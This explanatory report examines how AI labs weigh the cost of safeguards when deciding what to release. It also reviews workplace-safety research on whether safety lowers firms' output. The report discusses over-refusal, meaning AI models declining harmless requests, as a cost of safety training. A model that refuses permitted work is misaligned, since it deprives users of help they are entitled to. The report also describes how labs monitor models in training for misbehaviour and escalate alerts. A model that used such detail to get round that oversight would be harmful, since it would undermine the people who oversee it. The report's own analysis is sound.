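# How the perceived cost of safeguards shapes what AI labs ship

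## What does a safeguard cost, and who decides whether it ships?

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build large AI models and release new versions several times a year. Before and after each release, they decide what to do about the ways a model could cause harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or acting against its instructions. A safeguard is any measure that makes such harm less likely. Nearly every safeguard has a cost. It may make the model slightly worse at its work, annoy customers, use computing power or delay the launch. Someone in the company has to judge whether the protection is worth that cost.

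That judgement depends on how much the decision-makers believe a safeguard will cost. Companies will leave out worthwhile safeguards when they overestimate the cost, and ship measures that their users resent when they underestimate it. Outsiders can't easily establish how often AI companies make either mistake, because they rely mostly on the companies' own statements.

### Kinds of safeguard

| Safeguard | What it does | When the lab usually chooses it | Where the cost mainly falls |
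|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes dangerous material from the text a model learns from | Before training | Knowledge of neighbouring, harmless subjects |
| Safety training | Changes the model's own behaviour, for example so that it declines dangerous requests | During training, mostly late | General capability; harmless requests refused |
| Classifier | A separate, usually smaller AI system checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous | Before release, with adjustments afterwards | Harmless requests blocked; computing power; slower answers |
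| Fallback | Sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it | Together with a classifier | Weaker answers to harmless requests |
| Restricted access | Limits who can use a model or its riskiest abilities; under trusted access, vetted users get a version with fewer restrictions | Shortly before release | Lost customers; the work of vetting |
| Monitoring | Watches for misuse, or for a model misbehaving, so that staff can step in | During training and internal use, and after release | Computing power; investigators' time |
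| Isolation | Cuts a model in training or testing off from the internet and other systems | Before training and testing | Engineering work; slower research |

Some safeguards can replace one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for the most severe risks, sorts safeguards against malicious users by the argument each supports. OpenAI can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before they do serious damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. At least one of these arguments must hold for each plausible route to harm. A strict classifier that seems burdensome may therefore have a less burdensome substitute, and it makes sense to compare the classifier with that substitute as well as with having no safeguard.

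OpenAI uses tests of what a model can do to determine when it needs safeguards. A model rated High, meaning that it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical, meaning that it creates a new kind of threat, also needs them during development. In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, models and their safeguards had to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release.

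### Kinds of cost

The loss of general capability caused by safety training is called the safety tax or alignment tax. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or diverts, such as a nursing student's question about a toxin. Over-refusal is the model's own tendency to decline harmless requests. All three affect the user first and the company later, if the user complains or leaves.

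After a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI widened its monitoring of models in training. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more sophisticated and more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. False alarms can also cause delays, because OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false positive.

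In the same post, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned run on hold. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to research, but gave no figure. EconoTimes reported a further pause from 20 September to 1 October, and that OpenAI had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had since paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

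Lost revenue is harder to measure, because nobody observes the sales a company loses by making a product stricter or releasing it later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to make choices in line with its mission. He gave no figure, and a chief executive has an obvious interest in making this claim.

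Some costs are also one-time, while others recur. OpenAI noted in its framework that many safeguards carry over from one release to the next, so most releases may need few new ones. A manager who expects the next classifier to take as much effort as the first will probably overestimate the effort needed.

### The release decision

Under the formal procedure OpenAI has described, staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report sets out how harm could occur, what protects against it and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower conditions of release.

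OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The framework lets the board reverse a decision, and OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, wrote that the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

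It is less clear who does the work that informs these decisions. SiliconANGLE (2025) described OpenAI's head of preparedness as working across research, policy and product teams, and said the findings feed directly into release decisions. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) drew on a Financial Times report that the company had since divided that work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the preparedness team and said the research leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety.

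Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues check it for flaws. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The decision needs explicit approval from both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

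Neither company's rules set out a role for product or sales staff, who are most likely to hear from annoyed customers. These staff presumably give their views to the executives who make the decision.

Several kinds of document record these decisions. A safety framework, such as the two just described, sets the rules in advance. A system card reports how the lab tested a particular model, what the tests found and which safeguards the model has. Anthropic's Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover several models at once. OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should also be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

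Neither OpenAI's Safeguards Report nor Anthropic's Risk Report is required to state what each safeguard costs in capability, money or time. OpenAI's report must cover routes to harm, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence. Anthropic's must cover threats, evidence and mitigations, and explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. Yet cost plainly affects decisions. OpenAI wants its advisory group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and Anthropic concedes that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The cost estimate that decides the outcome may therefore appear only in an internal message, or never be written down.

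These procedures also cover only the most severe dangers. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most everyday choices, such as how readily a model should decline a medical question, carry much smaller risks, and the framework does not describe how OpenAI makes them.

### From measured cost to decision

The measured cost of a safeguard is the cost found in testing. The reported cost is what decision-makers are told, and the perceived cost is what they come to believe. They base their decision on the perceived cost, and errors can enter at every step before it.

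To measure how much capability a safeguard removes, a lab can run the model with and without it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) give reasons to distrust small differences in benchmark scores. They cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores are too close for the benchmark to separate them well. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The survey covers evaluation in general, not the effects of safeguards, but the same problems can affect tests of safeguards. A one-point drop after safety training may be noise, and a model may lose capability without its score on a saturated benchmark changing.

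Estimates then lose their qualifications when they are reported. OpenAI gave its monitoring estimate as a share of the compute being monitored and warned that the figure could vary. The summary line of Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) ‌gave it as "about 20% of compute overhead", which a hurried executive could take to mean a fifth of the company's whole computing bill. Estimates are probably slanted inside companies too, since the team that built a safeguard has reason to quote its most flattering number and the team with a launch date has reason to quote its worst.

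People at a lab can come to misjudge a safeguard's cost even after reading a careful report on it, because they hear complaints about blocked requests from named customers every day but don't see the incidents the safeguard prevented. Even an accurate belief about the cost doesn't determine whether the safeguard ships. The lab may have committed to adopting it whatever the cost, or a rival's launch may have changed how much cost the lab will accept.

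### A simple decision rule

A lab that considered only its own finances could ship a safeguard whenever the expected loss it avoids exceeds the perceived cost:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of an incident without the safeguard, p₁ is the yearly chance with it, L is the company's loss from an incident, and C is what managers believe the safeguard costs per year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 3% to 1%, and that an incident would cost the company $5 billion. The benefit is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million a year. Managers who believe the safeguard costs $200 million a year will skip it. If it actually costs $50 million a year, skipping it leaves the company $50 million a year worse off on average.

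An error about cost changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the $100 million threshold. Managers who estimated $90 million would be wrong by almost as much as the true cost, but would still ship the safeguard. If they estimated $200 million, no improvement to the safeguard would persuade them to ship it, because even one that removed the risk entirely would be worth only $150 million.

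The benefit is at least as uncertain as the cost. If the safeguard cut the risk only from 3% to 2.5%, it would be worth $25 million, and skipping it would be right even at the true cost of $50 million. So skipping a safeguard is not, on its own, evidence that a lab misjudged the cost. The rule also leaves out harm to people outside the company, except where the company would have to pay for it or chooses to count it, so a safeguard can fail this test and still be well worth having for everyone else.

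A lab can adopt a safeguard at the strength its safety staff proposed, skip it and release the model without it, or weaken it, for instance by setting a classifier to block fewer requests. In the invented case, suppose a weaker version cuts the risk from 3% to 2%, a benefit of $50 million, and managers put its cost at $40 million when it is really $10 million. They will choose it over the full version. The company then gains $40 million a year instead of the $50 million it could have gained, which is a much smaller mistake than skipping the safeguard.

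Delaying means holding the model back until the safeguard is ready, which adds the cost of waiting to the cost of the safeguard. Some labs have committed in advance to a form of this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the right mitigations are in place.

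There is no known public dataset of labs' decisions about which safeguards to ship. A useful one would list every safeguard a lab considered, the cost measured in tests, the cost reported to managers, what the managers believed it to be, and what they did. System cards mainly describe the safeguards that shipped. Rejected safeguards are the hardest for outsiders to learn about, and the lab itself may never learn what they would have cost.

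## Do safety practices lower productivity in ordinary firms?

Factories, mines and other ordinary workplaces have had to weigh the cost of safety for much longer than AI labs have. Researchers have used government records of injuries, inspections and closures at these workplaces to test whether making work safer lowers firms' output. The parallel with AI is loose, because workplace safety mainly protects a firm's own staff, while an AI safeguard mainly protects people outside the company. But the records let researchers compare large numbers of firms, which nobody can yet do for AI labs.

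### Injuries and survival in Oregon

Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. They found that organisations with a safe workplace were generally less likely to survive, and survived for less time. Organisations whose workers filed injury claims lasted up to 56% longer than safe ones, according to *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, a summary by one researcher's business school, Fisher College of Business. Most of the team had expected the opposite.

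The researchers counted disabling claims, in which an injured worker missed at least three days of work or could expect a permanent disability. They chose these severe injuries partly because under-reporting is less of a problem for them. They counted an organisation as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner.

The difference was largest among older and larger organisations, so the firms with the most money to spend on safety had the least financial reason to do so. Organisations with more than 100 employees were more likely to survive if they had claims than if they had none, until claims passed about $9 million in a quarter. Those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claim costs were more likely to harm young, small or fast-growing organisations.

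Few organisations, if any, can have come close to the $9 million limit. State of Oregon figures for 2014 show 19,249 resolved disabling claims at an average cost of $20,870, excluding deaths and permanent total disabilities. To reach the limit, a single employer would need about 430 average claims in three months, or roughly 9% of the statewide cost of such claims in an average three-month period. The researchers' statistical model probably produced the figure by extending a curve beyond most of the data.

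University press offices also described the main result in different ways. In *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*, Rosbach wrote for Oregon State University that companies with claims were in some cases more than 50% more likely to survive. University College Dublin's headline was *Study warns that companies providing safe workplaces are 20% more likely to go under* (2020). Lasting up to 56% longer, being 50% more likely to survive and being 20% more likely to close are different measures, and the 56% was the largest difference, not the typical one. Managers who read only one of these releases could get quite different ideas of what safety costs, depending on which one they read.

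### Did safety cause the closures?

The longer a firm lasts, the more time there is for someone to get hurt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every ten-person firm has a 10% chance of a disabling claim each year. A firm that closes after two years has a 19% chance of having had at least one claim, and a firm that lasts twenty years has an 88% chance. Anyone who simply compared firms with and without claims would find that those with claims lasted much longer, even though injuries had no effect on survival.

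The Oregon researchers expressed their limit in claims per quarter, so they probably tracked claims over time, which would avoid the crudest form of this error. They also compared organisations of similar size, but two 150-person firms in the same industry can still differ in exposure if one has most of its staff on the factory floor and the other has most of them in an office.

Causation could also run the other way. A firm with plenty of orders works long hours and hires inexperienced people, so it has more injuries, but it is also unlikely to fail. A firm that is winding down runs fewer shifts, so it has fewer injuries in the months before it closes. The researchers controlled for turnover, growth, output per worker, industry and calendar time, sometimes using stand-in measures. These controls should remove some of the problem, but probably not all, since a stand-in measure of growth won't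 capture everything that makes a firm busy.

Controlling for output per worker makes the study less useful for judging productivity. If unsafe firms survive because they get more work out of each employee, comparing firms with equal output per employee hides that advantage. The study measured survival, so it can't show how much a safety practice reduces output.

An absence of claims also doesn't show that a firm spent money on safety. The firm may have been lucky, its work may be less dangerous than its industry's average, or its injured workers may not have filed. In the invented example, a ten-person firm has no claims in nine years out of ten, whatever its managers do. We can therefore learn little about a small firm from a clean record, which may partly explain the weak result for firms with fewer than 30 employees.

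Anthony Veltri, one of the researchers, offered an explanation in *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. He said that as a firm takes on more work and cuts its buffers, both productivity and the likelihood of accidents rise, and that a firm that doesn't provide a safe workplace avoids that expense. This is plausible, but the data did not let the team identify the mechanism, as Fisher College of Business acknowledged in its summary of the study. The summary still concluded that the data refute the idea that improving safety generally improves profits, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a study of whether firms survived.

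The finding can be explained with fewer assumptions. University College Dublin concluded that workers and society bear most of the costs of poor safety. If that is right, a large firm can injure people without paying enough to threaten its business, whether or not safety practices slow its production. The Oregon data are good evidence for this, but much weaker evidence that spending on safety caused firms to close.

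### Random inspections in California

A fairer test would choose firms at random to make safer and leave similar firms alone. California's workplace safety agency came close to this when it picked some establishments for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 matched establishments that were eligible but not chosen. Strong demand or careless management can't easily explain a difference between the two groups, because neither affected which establishments the agency picked.

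Levine (2012) reported in testimony to Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The researchers found no fall in sales or credit ratings, no effect on employment or wages, and no damage to the firms' ability to stay in business.

This study has the strongest design of those reviewed here, and its result counts against the view that safety always reduces output. It doesn't rule out a small loss, however. Sales vary a great deal from firm to firm, so with about 400 establishments in each group, a drop of one or two percent could easily have gone unnoticed. Output per worker-hour could also have changed somewhat even though sales and employment were stable.

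The cost of an inspection also depends on what it makes a firm do. Inspectors look for breaches of existing rules, many of which are presumably cheap to fix, such as a missing machine guard. An ambitious safety programme could have a quite different cost. The INFORMS release on the Oregon study also described the effect of inspections as short-lived. If firms soon went back to their old habits, they would have seen few of the lasting costs or benefits.

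The California and Oregon results can both be true. The California researchers measured what happened when an outside inspection made a firm somewhat safer, while the Oregon researchers compared firms that differed in many ways besides safety. The inspected firms were also single-plant businesses, according to Harvard's summary of the inspection study (2012), whereas the survival advantage in Oregon was greatest among large organisations.

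### Safety certification and profits

Some firms adopt stricter safety management without an inspector's visit. OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary standard that required a firm to identify hazards, assess the risks, and set up and measure controls. An independent organisation audited the results. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 US-listed manufacturers that obtained certification between 1999 and 2011.

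Two theories of accidents lead to opposite predictions about how safety certification affects productivity. According to normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose steps follow one another with little slack. Safety work takes workers' time away from production, so productivity should fall after certification. According to high reliability theory, organisations can prevent accidents by controlling their processes closely. This control should also prevent defects and late deliveries, which would raise productivity. Fewer injuries would also save money on insurance, overtime and training replacements.

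Lo and colleagues used the year two years before certification as their baseline, since firms usually need 6 to 18 months to prepare. They matched each certified firm with control firms in the same industry that had between half and twice its assets and performed within 10% of its level on the measure being studied. Each certified firm had about 28 controls on average. The researchers then calculated the difference between each certified firm's actual performance and the performance expected if it had changed as its controls did.

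Over the four years ending two years after certification, the median firm's return on assets rose 1.41 percentage points more than expected. Its operating income per employee, the study's measure of labour productivity, rose about $3,100 more than expected, and its sales growth was 1.95 percentage points higher than expected. Results varied, however, and about 41% of certified firms did not do better than expected on return on assets.

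The timing gives some clues about the cause. Income per employee began to improve in the year firms started preparing for certification, before they had a certificate to show customers. The clearest gain in sales growth came in the year after certification, as one would expect if the certificate itself attracted buyers. Lo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in the year before preparation began. The benefits were larger in firms with more research spending or more employees relative to their assets, where operations tend to be more complex.

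But these firms chose to seek certification, so the result is weaker evidence than the Californian one. A new management team might improve how the whole factory runs, apply for the certificate and raise profits in the same two years. The certificate would then appear to have caused gains that came from the team's other work. Checking the earlier year can't rule this out, although Lo and colleagues described their sample as "free from endogeneity issues", meaning free from this kind of hidden cause. Other research on the same standard has reached conflicting conclusions about its financial benefits.

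The evidence that safety improved is weaker than it looks. Lo and colleagues measured safety by violations of regulations per 10,000 employees, and the certified firms started with an average of only 0.089, against 0.641 in their industries. By the year of certification, they had improved by an average of 0.21 relative to their controls. If these figures are on the same scale, the certified firms' own violations could have fallen by at most 0.089 on average, so much of the relative gain must have come from rising violations at the control firms. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) points out more generally that such standards require only certain processes and procedures, which a firm can have on paper and still injure people.

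The study is therefore decent evidence that large, already fairly safe manufacturers can adopt a demanding safety system without losing money. It provides little evidence about what happens when a regulator or customer forces a firm with a poor safety record to adopt one.

### Coal mines after a disaster

The clearest measurement of a trade-off between safety and productivity comes from underground coal mining. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) describes how directly the two can conflict. A speed limit on trucks slows production, gloves protect a miner's hands but make them clumsier, and building extra escape routes takes time away from digging coal.

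Simply comparing safe and unsafe mines would be misleading, because a well-run mine may be both safer and more productive. So the researchers studied what happened after disasters, which they defined as accidents that killed at least five people. The United States had five between 2000 and 2014, in four states. After a disaster, other mines nearby face more public anger if they have an accident, and a greater risk that authorities will treat it as negligence. Their managers may also come to think an accident more likely. These changes should lead the mines to put more effort into safety.

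The researchers compared each mine with its own record at other times, and adjusted for changes affecting all mines. They left out the five mines where the disasters happened, because physical damage could have reduced output there. They found quite different results in a separate analysis of mines where there had been a death but no disaster.

| Change | After a disaster at another mine in the state | After a death at the mine itself |
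|---|---|---|
| Coal produced per worker hour, second year | Down 11% | No significant change |
| Less severe accidents, second year | Down 18% | Down 14% |
| Deaths, second year | Down 80%, probably an overestimate | No significant change |
| Government inspections, first year | No significant change | Up 31% |

After a disaster, mines in the same state became safer and produced less coal per hour of work. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by more than 40% by the second year, which suggests that mines hired people to supervise safety rather than simply telling miners to work more slowly.

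Gowrisankaran and colleagues then put both effects into money. For deaths they used a figure of $6.5 million per life, which economists derive from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The fall in deaths was then worth $1.69 for each hour worked, and the fall in less severe accidents $0.24, for a total benefit of $1.93. To make up for the lost output, a mine would need about 12.1% more hours of labour. At $40 an hour, that comes to $4.84 for each hour it already used:

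$4.84 ÷ $1.93 ≈ 2.51

By this measure, the extra safety cost about two and a half times what it was worth. Assigning a higher value to a life would narrow the gap, but even at $9 million, the top of the range the researchers cite, the cost would be about 1.9 times the benefit. The two would be equal only at about $18 million.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Deaths at nearby mines were already unusually low in three of the eight quarters before a disaster, so the disaster probably didn't cause all of the 80% fall. That would make the extra safety look even more expensive. The estimates also rest on only five disasters, even though the data cover many mines and quarters, so something else that happened in one of the affected states could have changed the results. Gowrisankaran and colleagues described the evidence for a fall in productivity as limited in a 2015 draft, and the 11% figure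 comes from their 2018 revision.

The right-hand column of the table shows that after a single death, inspectors came more often and the mine had fewer minor accidents, with no significant loss of output. This resembles the Californian result, even though the trade-off between safety and output is supposed to be severe in mining. The improvement was smaller, however, because the rate of deaths and disabling injuries did not fall significantly.

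Another study of American coal mines points towards a trade-off between safety and productivity. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) found that safety got much worse under owners listed on the stock market, mainly in the mines where productivity rose the most.

### One system or two

Mark Pagell worked on both the Oregon study, in which safer organisations fared worse, and the certification study, in which they did better. One possible explanation, which Pagell has also worked on, is that the conflict between safety and productivity depends on how a firm manages its work.

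*Is Safe Production an Oxymoron?* (Pagell, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) reports ten case studies of how organisations manage safety and operations together. It concludes that a workplace can be both safe and productive, but that many facilities fail to be both because of the culture their managers create and the practices they adopt.

A year later, Pagell, Klassen and colleagues (2015) tested a more specific version in *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements*, using survey answers and official safety data from 198 manufacturing firms. Some plants manage safety and operations through a joint system, while others have separate and unequal functions, each with its own staff and priorities. The researchers found no trade-off between safety and operational performance in plants with a joint system. They concluded that safety and output affect each other indirectly,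 through the routines people follow at work.

Suppose a machine jams several times a day. The safety department requires workers to shut it down before clearing a jam, but the production department sets a quota that workers can meet only if it never stops. Workers can follow the rule and miss the quota, or reach into a running machine. Each department sees the other as the obstacle. A team responsible for both safety and output would have a reason to find out why the machine jams, and fixing the cause would remove both the danger and the lost time.

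Slack, the spare stock, time or capacity that lets people absorb a problem without rushing, probably matters too. *The differing impacts of operational and financial slack on occupational safety* (Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues, 2017) used data on 3,945 listed US firms and found that cutting operational slack harmed workers, though less in firms with more financial slack, such as retained earnings or room to borrow. The paper also cites research in which a 1% rise in the use of manufacturing capacity was associated with a 0.69% rise in workplace injuries. Joint management may be able to fix a badly designed routine, but spare capacity costs money however well departments coordinate.

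The evidence for joint management is suggestive at best. Ten case studies can show that safe and productive plants exist, but not how common they are or whether other plants could copy them. The survey covers more firms, but nobody assigned them to one system or the other. Good managers may coordinate their departments and also run safe, efficient plants for other reasons. If so, copying the joint system alone would achieve much less. A convincing test would introduce joint management at randomly chosen plants and track injuries and output for several years.

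Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite studies in mining, logging and construction that found that managerial attention and training could improve both safety and productivity. They also cite research that found nuclear power plants operated more safely and more efficiently after electricity markets were restructured. These examples suggest that the trade-off between safety and productivity is not inherent to dangerous work.

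Pagell holds that some businesses protect their workers and gain a competitive advantage from it, but that they are not typical. Even if joint management removes the trade-off, some managers may not know the option exists, or may already believe that safety and output conflict. For others the change may be expensive, and a firm that pays only a small part of the cost of its injuries has little reason to try.

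### Where the trade-off appears

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in the size of the improvement and in how safe the firms already were. The first measures a firm takes are usually the cheapest. By 2013 the death rate among American coal miners had fallen to about 4% of its 1900 level, so mines had presumably used up many of the easy improvements, and the further gains they made after a disaster were expensive. Rosbach wrote that preventing all harm to workers costs the Oregon companies more than not doing so, which can be true even if preventing the next tenth of the harm costs almost nothing.

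On this evidence, safety measures are likely to reduce output when they require extra staff, slower work or spare capacity, and much less likely to when they fix a neglected hazard or a bad routine. None of the studies supports a general figure for how much safety measures reduce output, and a manager who has seen one measure slow production can't assume the next one will too.

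## How do workers and managers come to see safety and output as opposed?

People decide whether to follow or pay for a safety measure based on how they think it affects output, even if they are wrong. Many believe that safety measures reduce output. They may be right, but they may also be overestimating the loss or acting on the belief in ways that make it come true. Psychologists have studied these beliefs mainly with questionnaires, while accounting researchers have looked for signs of them in injury records.

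### How workers judge what really matters

Almost every company says that safety comes first, so workers learn very little from hearing it. Dov Zohar, a management researcher at the Technion in Israel, has argued since 1980 that workers look for better evidence. Their perceptions of how much priority safety really has at their workplace are called the safety climate.

*A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) explains how workers come to see safety and output as opposed. On a quiet day, workers can't tell from a rule about wearing goggles whether safety or output comes first, because following the rule doesn't slow production. When production falls behind schedule, the supervisor has to either keep to the rule and accept the delay or tell the crew to skip it. A single incident could be an exception, but if the schedule repeatedly takes priority over safety, workers infer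 that the company will reward speed.

In a talk, Zohar (2016) said that workers ask, for example, whether the company rewarded a colleague for meeting a deadline even though he broke safety rules, and whether the production manager ignores shortcuts that save money. Zohar argued that if safe work earns less than unsafe work, taking the shortcut is the rational choice.

Zohar and Luria tested the theory on 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 manufacturing plants. Workers separately rated top management's and their own supervisor's commitment to safety. Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random and recorded how much of the behaviour they saw was safe, which averaged 66%. Groups that rated their supervisor more highly did behave more safely. The correlation was 0.38, so the ratings accounted for about 14% of the differences in safe behaviour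 between groups.

Ratings of top management also predicted behaviour, but only through the ratings of supervisors. Zohar and Luria's explanation is that supervisors hand out praise, criticism and good shifts every day, while company rewards such as pay rises are delayed and uncertain. Groups in the same company also differed, because supervisors had some freedom in how they applied its rules. A chief executive's sincere commitment to safety may therefore have no effect on how workers behave.

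The observers make this stronger evidence than a questionnaire alone, but the study can't show that supervisors caused the difference. Careful workers might behave safely and also think well of their boss. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, dealt with this problem by running an experiment at a company that makes large metal structures. They assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to receive none, almost entirely at random. (One supervisor chosen for feedback was about to retire and refused, so the researchers drew a replacement.)

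Students telephoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked what had seemed important to the supervisor in their most recent conversation. Supervisors in the feedback group saw their team's average ratings in two private sessions, six weeks apart, and set themselves goals. The researchers wanted these supervisors to discuss safety and production together, for example by mentioning the safety rule that mattered most for the job, instead of adding a general reminder to be careful.

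| Average score | With feedback: before | With feedback: after | Without feedback: before | Without feedback: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's emphasis on safety (1–3) | 1.84 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Supervisor's emphasis on speed (1–3) | 2.27 | 1.41 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 | 2.37 | 2.73 | 2.64 |
| Outside auditors' safety score (1–10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

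The auditors didn't know which teams were in which group, so their scores are the most convincing part of the result. A few conversations with supervisors changed what workers believed about priorities and improved conditions on the shop floor. However, the study covered only 26 teams at one company. The data on supervisors' messages also contain at least one error, since some averages for a third topic, teamwork, are below 1 on a scale that starts at 1.

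Supervisors who received feedback in Zohar and Polachek's study talked much less about speed, and their workers reported a lighter workload. The study did not measure output, so it is unclear whether the earlier pressure had made teams produce more, in which case the workers were right to see a conflict, or had only made the work more dangerous.

### When the job gets in the way

Even workers who trust their managers' intentions can feel that the job leaves no room for safe work. Researchers use the term "work-safety tension" for the feeling that working safely conflicts with doing the job well. In *The perceived compatibility of safety and production expectations in hazardous occupations*, McLain and Jarrell (2007) ask how compatible workers find the two demands. Pressure can also come from outside management. In *Understanding compliance with safe work practices*, Hu (2022) describes how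 electricians often have tight schedules and face pressure from clients.

Morrow, McGonagle and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships Between Psychological Safety Climate Facets and Safety Behavior*, compared the tension between safety and output with two other parts of safety climate. They surveyed maintenance workers at a large North American railway who regularly work under jacked-up rail cars. Of 635 workers selected, 421 returned the questionnaire. They answered questions about how committed they thought management was to safety, how much their coworkers valued it, and how far their duties interfered with working safely. They also reported how often they had done six unsafe things, such as working without fall protection where they could fall.

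The three perceptions together explained 18% of the variation in unsafe behaviour. To compare their contributions, the researchers predicted behaviour from every possible combination of the three and calculated how much each perception improved the prediction on average. Work-safety tension accounted for 73% of the explained variation, management's commitment for 19% and coworkers' attitudes for 8%. The researchers had expected management's commitment to contribute most. When they repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the data, tension reliably contributed more than the other two, but the order of management and coworkers was not reliable.

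The three perceptions together explained only 18% of the variation in unsafe behaviour. Tension's 73% is a share of that 18%, or about 13% of all the variation. The data also came from workers at a single railway, who reported their own behaviour at a single time. Someone who often skips fall protection has a motive to say that the job requires skipping it, so unsafe behaviour could lead workers to report tension. The questions about tension asked about the worker's own duties, which are closer to the worker's own behaviour than a manager's attitudes are, and this alone could strengthen the link.

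The 19% figure may also understate how much management matters. If managers set impossible schedules, the answers about tension would reflect that. Morrow and colleagues thought that when the job doesn't let workers work safely, they might see managers' talk about safety as insincere, or might believe that managers care but don't understand what the work requires. They also cited a study of nurses in which views of management had the strongest link with injuries and errors, so the ranking found at the railway may not apply elsewhere.

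Managers will learn about such a conflict only if workers tell them. In *Safety Climate Dimensions, Leader-Member Exchange, and Organizational Support*, Kath, Marks and Ranney used 636 questionnaires from maintenance staff at Canadian Pacific Railway to examine how free workers felt to raise safety concerns with supervisors. The best predictor was how workers perceived management's attitude to safety, followed closely by their relationship with their supervisor, and then by work-safety tension. Canadian Pacific also sponsored the study by Morrow and colleagues, so the two studies probably describe much the same workforce and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

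Workers who feel torn between safety and output may be less likely to say so, as Kath and colleagues predicted. They reported the opposite, that workers who felt more tension were more comfortable speaking up, but they may have misread the scores. They reversed the scoring on all but one of the tension questions, so a high score probably meant little tension. High scorers also thought better of their managers and supervisors, which makes sense if they felt less tension.

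This kind of silence would distort what managers believe about how much safety rules reduce output. Suppose a crew meets its quota by skipping a rule and nobody mentions it. The manager assumes that output is normal for a crew that follows the rules. When an inspector later enforces the rule, output falls, and the manager blames the rule, not knowing that the earlier output depended on skipping it.

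Workers' own experience can mislead them too. Zohar and Luria cite research showing that people give frequent, immediate results more weight than rare or delayed ones. A hypothetical mechanic saves ten minutes by repairing a machine without first cutting its power, and does this 200 times a year. If each repair carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury, the mechanic saves 33 hours a year and has a 98% chance of avoiding serious injury that year. Over 30 years, the habit carries a 45% chance of at least one serious injury, but in most years the mechanic would experience the rule only as a waste of time.

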